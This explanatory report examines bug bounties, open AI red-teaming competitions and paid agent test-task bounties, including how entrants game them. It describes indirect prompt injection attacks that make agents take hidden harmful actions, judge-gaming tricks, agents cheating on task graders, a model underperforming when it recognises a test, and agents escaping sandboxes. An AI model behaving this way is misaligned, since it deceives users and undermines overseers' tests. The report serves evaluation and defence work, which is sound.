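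Contributors can run the same kind of check themselves. The builder of a tool that looks for flaws in Rust software wrote in a post on Openwall (2026) that the main quality gate was confirming findings by running the code. By August the tool had produced 63 confirmed findings, and maintainers had fixed or otherwise resolved 33 of the problems reported to them.

Reproducing a reported problem shows that it happens, but not that it matters. In May 2026 a scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. Google had a similar problem with reports of real coding mistakes in parts of a program that never run.

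### Limits, reputations and private tiers

A submission limit caps how much of the buyer's time one person can waste. GitHub's public programme limits newcomers to four reports until they have a good enough record. Suppose someone sends reports that each have a 1% chance of earning $500. A hundred of them would earn the sender $500 on average and take the buyer 300 hours to check, at three hours each. With a limit of four, the sender can expect only $20 and the buyer loses at most 12 hours. But the limit works only if it is hard to open another account, and an honest newcomer with five good finds has to hold one back.

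Reputation scores have the same weakness. HackerOne lowers a user's score when a project rejects a report as not applicable. Stenberg found that this worried experienced users only mildly and hardly worried newcomers, who could return a week later under a new name. Most people who report to curl have never done so before, so there is little record to go on. Even the false report of a memory bug in December 2023 came from a user with a decent reputation. Scores are more useful for choosing which reports to read first than for judging whether they are valid.

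Private tiers use a record as a reward. GitHub now pays three to four times as much in its private programme as in its public one:

| Severity | Public reward | Private reward | Finds needed to qualify | Public rewards for those finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 | $1,750 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 | $8,000 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 | $10,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 | $10,000 |

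GitHub wants people to earn more by submitting better reports, not more of them. Its entry rules only partly serve this aim, since seven minor finds earn the same invitation to the private VIP tier as one critical find. Public rewards also fell by at least half at every level (The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026)). A newcomer who finds two critical flaws therefore has a reason to report one, wait for an invitation and then report the other for at least $20,000 more, leaving the second flaw unfixed in the meantime. GitHub could remove this incentive by paying private rates for any critical find.

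### Refundable deposits

Contributors can be asked to pay a small deposit with each report, which they get back if the report is valid. Without a deposit, a junk report that takes almost no effort to write and has a 1% chance of earning $500 is worth $5 on average, so sending a thousand is worth $5,000. A deposit above $5.05 makes such reports unprofitable. The break-even figure is slightly more than $5 because one deposit in a hundred is returned. With a $5 deposit, a skilled researcher whose reports are valid half the time loses only $2.50 per report on average, against an expected reward of $250.

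The necessary deposit grows with the bounty. At the same 1% chance, a $25,000 bounty needs a deposit of about $250, which many honest people would be unwilling or unable to risk. Deposits also don't stop people who are sincerely wrong. Someone convinced by an AI system that a flaw is real will expect to get the money back, and Stenberg thought many of curl's junk reporters believed they were helping.

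Deposits exclude people who have no way to pay across borders, people for whom $5 is a lot of money, and people who need to stay anonymous. They also put off people who stumble on a flaw and would report it as a favour. Stenberg decided against a fee partly because it would keep out some people with legitimate finds, and partly because international payments and disputed charges would create more work. In the model by Oyama and colleagues, such requirements drove away most experts.

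A buyer that keeps forfeited deposits profits from rejecting reports. It could instead give that money to charity and refund anyone whose demonstration ran as described, even if the fault did not qualify. Contributors would then lose their deposits only if their reports failed a mechanical test. Where software can run that test for a few cents, the buyer may not need a deposit.

### Reports about model behaviour

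Much of this also applies to jailbreaks and other faults in AI models. A screenshot of a harmful answer is like a software report without a demonstration, and a buyer should ask for the exact input and the model version instead. A laboratory that hosts its own model and keeps records of conversations has an advantage over curl, because it can look up whether the model produced the output.

Reproduction needs more care, because a model fault may appear only some of the time. Someone who tries a prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing a failure that occurs on 1% of attempts, and can then submit the one bad answer. The buyer's software should therefore rerun the prompt many times. If it accepts a report only when the fault appears at least twice in 20 runs, it will reject about 98% of reports of faults that occur 1% of the time and accept about 99% of those that occur 30% of the time. For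 the most dangerous subjects, the buyer needs more runs or a lower threshold.

Duplicates are harder to define. Two software bug reports are duplicates if they trace back to the same mistake in the code, and one patch fixes both. Two jailbreaks with different wording may or may not exploit the same weakness, and there is no line of code to check. The buyer can test whether its fix for the first also stops the second, but a broad fix may stop methods that have little in common. It is fairer to compare the methods themselves and explain the decision to the contributor.

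Rating severity is the step that transfers least well from software to model behaviour. Software teams disagree about severity even when they know exactly what the code does, and Stenberg finds that AI systems, like human reporters, are still bad at distinguishing a vulnerability from a bug. With model behaviour, buyers may not agree on what counts as a fault. For example, GitHub's bounty generally excludes cases in which a user gives an AI tool text containing hidden instructions, because the user chose to trust the text, but OpenAI's public safety bounty pays for some attacks of this kind.

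Expert review should come last because it costs the most. If automatic reruns remove 70 of every 100 reports, a chemist or biologist has to read only 30. In a contest with set questions, software can also do the first grading, as it did in Anthropic's public test, provided that a person reviews appeals.

curl's openness is harder to copy. It publishes rejected reports as well as accepted ones, so anyone can see whether its decisions are consistent. A laboratory can't do this with dangerous methods, but it can publish how many reports it rejected at each step, and let an outside expert under a confidentiality agreement review a sample of the rejections.

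## Preventing gaming in open red-teaming competitions

A bounty for breaking safeguards may bring in a few reports a month, while a public competition can bring in tens of thousands of successful attacks in four weeks. Software has to judge almost all of these attacks. Entrants soon notice what scores well, and they can then make money from results that score highly but aren't useful.

### From test environment to payout

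The security company Gray Swan ran a large open red-teaming competition with AISI in March and April 2025. The organisers wrote 44 simulated jobs for AI agents, each with tools, rules and a target behaviour that entrants had to bring about. In one, a medical clerk agent could look up 100 invented patients but was allowed to discuss only the current user's records. Entrants had to get it to reveal another patient's records. Because the tools were simulated, an agent could break its rules without harming anyone.

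*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which entrants attacked 22 models without knowing which was which. When entrants thought an attack had worked, they submitted the conversation and quickly received an automatic verdict. Depending on the targeted behaviour, the verdict came from a short program that checked what the agent had done, a majority vote of three language models, or both. Entrants could appeal against a limited number of rejections each day. A stronger model reviewed each appeal first, and a person at AISI decided the cases still in dispute.

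In Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, each accepted attack, or break, moved the entrant up a leaderboard. According to the rules, $86,000 of the $171,800 in prizes went to the entrants with the most breaks, and $45,000 was split equally per break. Another $25,800 went to the first entrants to break a model on a whole set of behaviours, and $5,000 went to newcomers. The last $10,000 paid for examples of agents refusing harmless requests, which reveal models that resist attacks by refusing too much.

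### The main competitions

Early contests were smaller or less formal. In 2023 the hacking convention DEF CON held a generative AI red-teaming challenge. More than 30,000 people attended the convention, according to a winner's account (CSET, *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*), but that figure includes people who did not attack models. The online contest HackAPrompt also took place that year. In a 2024 contest for attackers and defenders, 163 teams registered and 35 broke at least one defence (*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, 2024).

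| Competition | Entrants | Prize money | Targets | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's first contest, autumn 2024 | 631 | $40,000 | 25 models | 100,000 |
| Gray Swan and AISI agent challenge, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | $171,800 | 22 models | 1.8 million |
| OpenAI's challenge on Kaggle, August 2025 | More than 5,900 | $500,000 | One model | Not counted |
| Gray Swan's contest on hijacked agents, late 2025 | 464 | $40,000 | 13 models | 272,000 |
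| Gray Swan's relaunched Arena, October 2026 | Not announced | $300,000 | Agents from several companies | Not announced |

The figures for 2024 come from Gray Swan. In the 2025 agent challenge, entrants made more than 62,000 successful attacks and got every model to show every target behaviour. Attacks hidden in material the agent read, such as a web page, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests.

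The contest in late 2025 therefore concentrated on hidden attacks. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and left no sign of it in its reply to the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report 8,648 successful attacks in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

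OpenAI's challenge used no running score. Teams looked for new faults in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download, and could submit up to five distinct issues with a reproducible report on each (*Red‑Teaming Challenge*). A panel of experts from OpenAI and other labs chose ten winners, who received $50,000 each, according to Turkmenportal's *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD vulnerability search competition*. More than 600 entries were ranked (MCML, *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge*, 2025), so roughly one in 60 won a prize.

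Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the October 2026 contest, which was again about hidden attacks and added new scenarios each week until 2 November. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the targets as production agent harnesses, the software companies build around a model to let it act.

### Submitting variants of one find

Suppose a contest pays $50 for each success. One entrant finds a single weakness and submits it in 20 slightly different wordings. Another finds four unrelated weaknesses and submits each once.

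| Scoring rule | One idea in 20 variants | Four ideas, one submission each |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for every success | $1,000 | $200 |
| Group similar successes and pay once per group | $50 | $200 |
| Pay once per target behaviour, however different the methods | $50 | $50 |

Paying for every success gives most of the money to the entrant who found less. Grouping successes corrects this, but the last rule makes the groups too broad. If all four weaknesses lead to the same behaviour, the second entrant earns nothing for the last three and has no reason to report them. The company may then repair one weakness and believe it has fixed the problem.

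Variants can also mislead a company that trains its models on the results. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools, one of which produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a small model on each set and then attacked it in new ways. At worst, the new attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the model trained on the larger set, and on 11 against the other. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers attribute it partly to the tools repeatedly rewording a few tricks.

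Deciding automatically which successful attacks are alike is difficult. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies, but changing a comma is enough to get past such a check. Rules based on wording do little better. One automated tool that Zorz describes was required to produce varied attacks, and it met the requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

For their analysis, Dziemian and colleagues had software turn each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They linked two attacks if their similarity was above 0.8, where 1 means identical, and treated all attacks connected by links as one group. This works for finding patterns but would be risky for deciding payments, because links form chains. If attacks A and C each have a similarity just above 0.8 to B, they share a group even though their similarity to each other can be as low as about 0.28. An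 entrant with a new idea could lose the payment because someone else's attack was similar to both the new attack and an old one.

Gray Swan's 2025 rules counted only one break per person, model and behaviour. This rule is easy to apply and leaves no room for dispute. It stops an entrant from earning 20 credits for 20 variants of an attack on the same model and behaviour, but the same idea can still earn credit on every other model and behaviour. In the late 2025 contest, one entrant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models.

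A weakness that appears in 21 scenarios is worse than one that appears in a single scenario, but it is still one idea. A contest could pay $50 for the idea and $5 for each further scenario, or $150 in this case. People would have to check the groups of submissions that earn the most, and entrants would need a way to challenge how their submissions were grouped.

The cap can also cause ties at the top of the leaderboard. In Gray Swan's published 2025 results, five people tied on 924 breaks, which suggests they had reached the maximum. Speed alone decided which of them received $2,000 for first place and which received $1,000 for fifth. Adding harder targets would have separated them by skill.

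### Copying other entrants

Entrants who see a successful attack can submit it as their own. The 2025 challenge banned entrants from sharing attacks until 30 days after it ended, and the platform's general rules forbid sharing until the organisers have awarded all prizes (Gray Swan). The ban protects finders, but it stops entrants from learning from each other and delays warnings to companies outside the contest. Organisers also can't easily see whether friends are sharing attacks in private messages.

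Organizers could look for copies by comparing submissions, but similar attacks do not prove copying. In the late 2025 contest, nine entrants contributed to one group of near-identical attacks. Dziemian and colleagues point out that people may arrive at the same template because they know the same earlier techniques. Disqualifying everyone in such a group would punish any honest entrants in it.

Organizers can also pay only the first person to submit each idea. A copier then earns nothing unless the finder is slow to submit. However, someone who independently makes the same discovery an hour later also earns nothing, and the rule rewards speed over care. It also requires reliable timestamps. In 2025, an attack that a human judge accepted on appeal kept its original submission time for the first-break prizes, so the finder did not lose priority because of the automatic judge's mistake.

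OpenAI's challenge asked for vulnerabilities that nobody had identified before (Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*). This rules out copying from rivals or published work, but judges have to know the published work well enough to recognise it.

### Entering under several names

A limit of one break per person depends on identity checks, because someone with a second account can collect the same credits twice. Prizes for beginners are even easier to game. The 2025 challenge paid $100 to each of the first 50 new users to score a break, so someone who scored a break from each of ten new accounts could have taken $1,000 of the $5,000 total.

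Gray Swan prohibits multiple registrations and, in 2025, paid only people who had earned at least $100 in total, carrying smaller sums over to later competitions. This threshold makes it less profitable to spread ordinary breaks over many accounts, but it doesn't deter people from opening extra accounts to claim the newcomer prize, which meets the threshold by itself. It also delays payment to honest people with small earnings. At $5 a break, an example value given in the rules, an experienced entrant with ten breaks and no other prize would have had to enter another competition to receive the $50.

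Checking identity only when someone is about to be paid costs less than checking everyone at the start, but the organisers would have to recalculate the rankings whenever they removed a false account.

### Holding finds back

An entrant may hold back a discovery if it will earn more later. Gray Swan's prize money for the most breaks in a week rose from $10,500 in each of the first two weeks to $20,000 in the third. But entrants had little to gain by waiting, because submissions were private and an idea used in the first week could be reused on the new behaviours in the third.

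Holding back an attack makes more sense between competitions than within one. Gray Swan gives participating laboratories the attacks on their own models, so a laboratory may repair a weakness before the next contest. Prizes can also change a lot between contests, from $40,000 in late 2025 to $300,000 in October 2026. Someone who found a general method near the end of a small contest could reasonably keep it for a larger one. No published figures show how often this happens.

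Bonuses for being first and tie-breaks based on speed encourage people to submit early, but the effect depends on how time is measured. Suppose two entrants each break ten behaviours. The first breaks nine on day 1 and the last on day 20, while the second submits all ten on day 10. Microsoft's contest on hidden attacks broke ties by the average time of each team's successes, which would put the first entrant ahead (2.9 days against 10). The final tie-break in the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile industry's trade association, GSMA, was the time of the last success, which would put the second ahead. Microsoft's rule discourages hoarding better because every delayed find worsens the average. Under GSMA's rule, an entrant can hold nine finds without penalty while looking for the tenth.

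Any reward for speed favours people who are free when the contest opens. In 2025, new behaviours appeared on Saturdays at 1 p.m. US Eastern time, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia. Organisers could reduce this advantage by treating all submissions from the first 24 hours as simultaneous.

### Satisfying the judge without causing the harm

Automatic judges check written criteria, and entrants look for outputs that meet the criteria but miss their purpose. One task in 2025 was to make an agent speak French, which its instructions forbade. An entrant asked it to repeat "week-end" 100 times, and the judge accepted the output because the word is French and the repetition reached the minimum length. Another task was to make an agent knowingly overcharge for insulin. Some entrants gave the agent false information that made the high price seem fair, so it made the sale without the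 intent the task was meant to test.

Organisers can respond to gaming with stronger judging models, more testing before the contest, and examples that show the judge which entries break the spirit of a rule. Zou and colleagues recommend all three because written criteria often can't draw an exact boundary. But a stricter judge also rejects more of the genuine attacks. Zou and colleagues applied one after the contest, when no prize depended on the verdict, before choosing attacks for a permanent test set.

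In the late 2025 contest, the language-model judge did not see the attacker's text, which made it harder for an attack to influence the judge as well as the agent. But without this text, a judge can't detect when an entrant supplied the forbidden content and merely got the model to repeat it. Some entrants did this in disguised form in an earlier 2025 contest, and the judges missed some of those cases even though they saw the whole conversation. Programs that check an agent's actions are harder to fool, and 39 of the 41 scenarios in the late 2025 contest used one, usually together with the language-model judge.

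Zou and colleagues found these mistakes by reading a subset of accepted submissions but published no error rate. Anthropic's 1% figure for the automatic grader in its February 2025 demonstration is the rate of missing verdicts, not wrong ones.

Even a low rate of judging errors can distort the results for a strong model. In the late 2025 contest, about 60 of roughly 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Across all models, entrants submitted about a quarter of their attempts for judging. If the same share applied to Opus, the judges considered about 3,000 submissions, and wrongly accepting 1% of the failures would produce about 29 false successes, or half of the recorded total. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had nearly 1,700 recorded successes, the same error rate would account for only about 2% of them.

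Human review in 2025 did little about errors of this kind. AISI and its American counterpart helped to calibrate the automatic judges, and AISI's staff decided the final appeals. But entrants appeal only rejections, so appeals don't catch entries that were wrongly accepted. An organiser should also have people check a random sample of accepted entries. If they found ten mistakes in a sample of 200, the error rate among all accepted entries would probably be between 3% and 9%. Checking every break by the top entrants before paying the largest prizes would cost more but protect the prize money.

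Appeals are still worth having. GSMA's rules made its decisions final, ruled out correspondence about them and allowed it to change the judging criteria without notice. This saves staff time but leaves entrants with no protection against a faulty judge.

An attack can also pass judging by luck. Entrants in the late 2025 contest could try an attack many times and submit only the attempt that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Requiring attacks to succeed repeatedly, as a bounty can, would remove most flukes but multiply the computing needed for a contest this large.

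### Attacking only the weakest model

If every successful attack earns the same amount, entrants will target the models that are easiest to break. The buyer then receives thousands of attacks on a model already known to be weak. These attacks are also less informative about other models. In the reruns, none of the attacks taken from the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that had broken Opus worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

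Hiding the models' names helps spread entrants across models at first. In the late 2025 contest, the platform gave each entrant a different set of invented names and a random model to start with, and most models attracted between 130 and 160 people. Entrants can still discover by trial which model is easiest to break, and hidden names keep them from learning where a product they use is weak.

The cap of one break per model and behaviour goes further, because an entrant who has exhausted the weakest model has to move on to another. But breaking the strongest model still earns no more than breaking the weakest. An organiser could offer more for harder targets, but if it judges difficulty in advance and overrates a target, entrants will concentrate on that target for easy points. Microsoft avoided this by adjusting each level's points according to how many teams solved it, so that harder levels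 earned more.

Organisers can similarly use results to set cash prizes. Suppose each combination of model and behaviour has a $1,000 prize, split equally among the people who break it. Each person gets $5 if 200 succeed, or $500 if only two do. Nobody has to estimate the difficulty in advance, but entrants don't know what a find is worth until the contest ends. Splitting the prize also makes second accounts more profitable, because someone who breaks a hard combination alongside one rival could use them to claim extra shares.

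Expert panels can judge entries without counting breaks. At the DEF CON convention in 2025, Gray Swan held a small contest with four $250 prizes for the attacks that most impressed the judges (Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*). OpenAI's Kaggle panel also gave an honourable mention to a study of a model that deliberately performs worse when it recognises a test (ndurner, in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*), which would have earned little in a contest scored by the number of breaks. Panels can ignore variants of the same attack and breaks of easy targets, but their decisions are less predictable, and experts can't read 62,000 entries.

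### AI agents as entrants

Automation makes most of these problems worse. At $5 a success, the 7,132 attacks from the tool Zorz describes would have earned more than $35,000. The 2025 challenge required people to write every attack by hand. An organiser can detect thousands of submissions a minute, but not an entrant who asks a chatbot for ideas and types them in. The rule also makes the contest less realistic, since real attackers can use any tools they like.

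The rules of the relaunched Arena require a person to drive each AI agent being tested. Anyone who ignores an agent that starts misbehaving is barred from that contest and future ones, Kahn reports. This rule is mainly about safety. Gray Swan also tests whether agents can escape its simulated environments and monitors what they do. Requiring a human driver also limits the pace of submissions, but supervision alone does not show who thought of an attack.

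Other contests welcome AI help. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle*, a security contest with $100,000 in prizes, let entrants use AI agents at any point, partly to learn where agents outperform people. In tests by the training company Hack The Box, teams with AI solved problems faster, but the best human team solved more of them (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*). Those tests involved breaking into computer systems, so the results may differ for attacks on a model's safeguards.

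Separate leaderboards for entrants who use AI and those who don't would let a buyer compare the two groups. The AI-assisted group would need a limit on attempts, or the prize would go to whoever could afford the most computing time. The unassisted leaderboard would still depend on entrants being honest about not using AI.

### Do the results estimate real risk?

A success rate of 0.5% in a contest may overstate or understate how often real attacks would work. Unlike most real attackers, entrants in the late 2025 contest could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked companies to switch off extra filters. But each attack had only one turn to work, whereas a real attacker might build up over several. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks only.

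The rate also depends on who enters and when a model is added. Suppose skilled people make 100 attempts and succeed 10% of the time, while beginners make 900 attempts and succeed 0.1% of the time. The overall rate is about 1.1%. If the beginners stay away next time, it rises to 10%, although the model has not changed. OpenAI's o3 was added late to the 2025 challenge, when entrants already had methods that worked on other models, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have raised o3's rate.

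Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves. In the late 2025 contest, the success rate of attacks on a model was not clearly related to how many people attacked it, and the order of the models stayed largely stable over time. Rerunning the same 2,679 attacks on the models, apart from image-based ones that some could not process, removed most of the differences in effort. Claude Opus 4.5 remained the strongest, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest in the contest, did better than two others. A company should therefore not give much weight to a difference of one or two places.

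The attack success rate per attempt is the wrong measure for a buyer worried about a determined attacker, who can try many times. When tested with attacks selected from the 2025 challenge, most agents broke their rules on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 tries.

Trends over time are even harder to interpret. If successes fall from one contest to the next, the models may have improved, or the best attackers may have left. The top entrant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, but Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

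Organisers could keep one old model, unchanged, in every contest to help tell whether a lower attack success rate reflects better safeguards or changes in the contest. If the success rate on that model fell from 5% to 2%, the cause would have to be weaker entrants, less effort or harder scenarios. Sponsors would then know not to credit a similar fall on their new models to better safeguards.

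## Commissioning test tasks for AI agents

A buyer needs test tasks to learn what an agent can do when it tries, whereas competitions show whether people can make it misbehave. METR and AISI both invited outsiders to write such tasks in 2024. METR paid according to how long a professional would need to do the task, and AISI paid according to how long the task took to build.

### From idea to finished task

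Suppose a contributor proposes a task about an invented bus company. The company's timetable program sometimes prints the wrong arrival time, and the agent has to find the cause and fix it. A professional programmer would need about ten hours.

In its original call for tasks, *Bounty*, METR asked for ideas whose difficulty would not change over time, so the timetable program should not depend on a live website, which might change or disappear.

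The contributor then writes a specification. METR's *Specification* suggests covering the files and tools the agent gets, the exact instructions, the steps of a solution, the time a person would need and the scoring. METR offered feedback within a few days and recommended getting it before building anything, when design faults are still easy to fix. If the planned solution depends on knowing that the bus company changes its clocks on an unusual date, a reviewer can ask how the agent would find that out.

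Next, the contributor builds the task by writing code to set up the agent's working environment and code to score the result. METR also asked for tests of the task itself.

The last step before submission is a quality-assurance run, in which someone other than the author attempts the task. METR's *Quality Assurance* requires the tester to work with the same resources as an agent, know nothing about the solution and be fairly skilled in the subject. The tester times the work, logs progress at regular intervals (such as every 30 minutes) and answers review questions at the end.

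METR waived the full test run in two cases. If the task came from work the author had already completed, such as a homework assignment, the author only had to document its history and check that the software and scoring worked. If the task was too long to test in full, the tester could read the instructions, look through the files, describe an approach and use hints to work faster.

### Which checks find which faults

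| Fault | Example in the timetable task | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing file | The author forgot to include the list of bus stops | A person attempts the task in the agent's environment |
| Ambiguous instruction | "Correct the times" could mean the printed or the stored times | The tester knows only what the instructions say |
| Scoring that is too narrow | A correct repair fails because it differs from the author's | The author scores several right and wrong solutions |
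| Shortcut to a passing score | The agent finds the expected times in a file and copies them | An AI agent attempts the task with orders to cheat |
| Leak into training data | The author described the fault on a public forum | No reliable check, so secrecy has to start with the first draft |

Ivan Bercovich reviews tasks for Terminal Bench, a public set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes the most common fault as instructions written by AI, which tend to be wordy and to help the agent succeed. Other tasks are hard for uninteresting reasons, such as an output format so strict that an agent fails for adding a dollar sign to a number. Some scoring code checks whether the agent installed specific software that the instructions never mentioned.

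A human tester can easily miss shortcuts, because an honest person does the work instead of looking for ways around it. Bercovich therefore has AI agents try to cheat on each proposed task and studies what they do. An audit found that agents could cheat on more than 15% of the tasks in five public sets. Outsiders could do this audit because the tasks were public. A secret set might have just as many faults, but only its owner could find them.

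When an agent fails, the buyer has to find out whether the task was hard or unfair. Bercovich suggests running the agent five times and looking for what the failures have in common. In one case, GPT-5 got stuck in a text editor it could not operate, which is weak evidence about whether it could have solved the underlying problem.

According to *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues), AISI accepted a successful run by either a person or a leading model as evidence that a task worked. A model run is cheaper, but the model may have passed by using a shortcut. AISI also preferred tasks that models would not master for another 12 to 24 months, and only a person could provide the evidence for the hardest of these.

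### METR's payment formula

METR paid a base rate of $300 for each hour that a professional would need to complete the task, excluding time spent waiting for a computer. It could pay less for steps that repeated earlier ones and for steps without evidence that they worked. It could pay up to 50% more for tasks that were unusual, relevant to a threat and easy to run.

Suppose the tester covers only eight of the ten hours in the timetable task. METR did not publish the reduced rate for untested steps, so this example assumes half the full rate. The payment is then 8 × $300 + 2 × $150 = $2,700, or $4,050 with the largest bonus. Testing the last two hours would add $300 to the base payment, or $150 for each extra hour of the tester's time, so it would usually be worth doing.

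These sums have to cover all the work. If a fully tested task earns $3,000 and the tester is paid $1,000 of that, the author keeps $2,000. That is $100 an hour if the task took 20 hours to build, but about $33 an hour if it took 60.

In an earlier bounty for programs with very difficult bugs, METR offered $60 for each hour a contributor spent putting the program into the required format, with a minimum of $200. A bug that takes 20 hours to solve and three hours to prepare would earn $200 on those terms and $6,000 at the later base rate. METR later paid by task length because it believed difficult tasks take more effort to develop and reveal more about an agent's abilities.

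### Who gains from a long test

METR let the author and tester divide the bounty however they liked. If they split it equally and report 13 hours instead of ten, each gets $450 more. A tester who reports a serious fault delays the payment and may lose it. So both the author and the tester gain from a long test that finds nothing wrong.

This can affect the result even if nobody lies, because the tester has no reason to hurry. METR encouraged testers to use AI tools to finish faster, but every hour saved could cost the pair $300.

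METR had several ways to limit exaggerated task times. Testers on programming tasks had to save their work often and link each entry in the timing log to a saved version, so anyone faking the log would also have to fake matching progress in the work. METR could also do its own run of a task, and it had the final say on the time estimate. The people it hired to time tasks had an incentive to work quickly, because they earned a bonus for finishing fastest on top of $100 an hour (METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*).

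These controls are weakest for the longest tasks, which also earn the most. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task its writer built for HCAST, one of METR's task suites. Nobody METR hired to time the task completed it, so METR based its estimate mainly on the hours reported by a tester the writer had recruited. The writer trusted the tester but was uneasy that both of them earned more if the reported hours were higher. METR's data also listed the task's easy version at 18 hours and its hard version at ten.

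The writer then recalculated METR's published trend in AI progress without the tasks whose lengths were estimated, and the trend hardly changed. METR may have corrected the estimates well, or most of these tasks may have been so hard that models failed them whatever their listed length. In the second case, errors in the estimates will matter more as models improve.

A buyer could avoid much of the problem if it chose the testers and paid them by the hour, plus a reward for each confirmed fault. But it would then have to find a suitable tester for every subject, which METR left to its contributors.

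### Paying for development time

AISI ran its bounty in two stages. Contributors first submitted a design, by a deadline that AISI moved from 30 November to 14 December 2024 because of unexpectedly high interest. Those who passed received £2,000 for computing costs and had until 15 March 2025 at the latest to build the task, with feedback along the way. AISI expected to pay £100–200 per development hour for a successful task, or £3,000–15,000 in total. That implies 30 to 75 hours of work, if the lower rate goes with the smaller total and the higher rate with the larger.

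The two methods favour different tasks. The examples below are invented and use £150 an hour, the middle of AISI's range.

| Task | Hours for a professional to do it | Hours to build it | Payment by task length | Payment by development time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a bug in an existing program | 10 | 20 | $3,000 | £3,000 |
| Investigate a fault in a simulated office network | 10 | 80 | $3,000 | £12,000 |
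| Solve a long puzzle with few files | 40 | 20 | $12,000 | £3,000 |

Under payment by length, the builder of the office network earns $37.50 an hour and the builder of the puzzle earns $600, so contributors will avoid tasks with elaborate environments even if the buyer needs those tasks. Payment by development time removes this bias, but the buyer can't see how many hours someone worked, and a slow contributor may cost more than a quick one. AISI reduced this risk by basing payment on the time a task required and on how well the result met its criteria, so it could reject inflated claims.

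Long development does not guarantee a useful task. The task Bercovich spent the most time on required an agent to install Windows XP on a simulated computer. The installation alone took 30 to 60 minutes, and the task never entered the official Terminal Bench set because it was too slow to run.

### Keeping tasks secret

To keep tasks out of training data, METR's *Introduction* told contributors not to post details on the public web, to keep cloud files private and to avoid AI assistants that might train on what they typed. AISI reviewed tasks in private copies of its template and required a canary string, a unique code that people can later search for to find out whether a model's training data included the file. The string can't prevent a leak, and it won't reveal one if someone describes the solution in their own words.

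METR gave each HCAST task one of four privacy labels, from fully private to easy for a model to memorise. The labels depend on trust because, as the HCAST contributor pointed out, METR could hardly have known whether someone who wrote a "fully private" task had reused its ideas elsewhere. The date a task was written is firmer evidence, because a model can't have trained on a task written after the model's training ended.

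Using only the most secret tasks would make the results less precise. Of the 170 tasks in METR's analysis, 32 were HCAST tasks with the strictest label, though METR had also kept a set of very short tasks private. One of the analysis's authors replied to the contributor that using only those 32 HCAST tasks would make the margins of error about 2.3 times as wide, even before counting the loss of results from older models.

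### What became of the two bounties

METR stopped accepting new submissions on 18 November 2024, after paying out more than $100,000. At the base rate, that would buy about 330 task-hours, or 33 ten-hour tasks. METR's *Pausing the Bounty* described the pause as indefinite and invited people to develop tasks as contractors instead, but gave no reason. The author who replied to the HCAST contributor later wrote that creating good tasks from scratch is very expensive and that METR had spent over $150,000 on timing people, but this was to explain why the analysis used so few tasks, not why the bounty closed.

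METR still hires contractors for this work. In August 2026 it advertised for a remote contractor to write tasks, check existing ones and time them (METR's *Task Development Engineer*). A contractor can report a faulty task without losing a bounty.

AISI has not published how many tasks its bounty produced or what it paid for them. In July 2025 the UK government awarded Rethink Priorities UK, one of 18 bidders, a £5 million contract for research and evaluations on AI's cyber and autonomous abilities (DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025)). Quality counted for 70% of the decision and price for 20%. The award notice does not mention the bounty, so it does not show that the contract replaced the bounty.

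### The market for training environments

Safety organisations now compete with AI laboratories that buy similar tasks for training. A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from automatic scores. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people in this market. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for training environments outnumbered those for tests by 10 or 20 to one. Investors expect demand to continue, and in July 2026 the start-up Bespoke Labs raised $40 million to build environments for both training and testing (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

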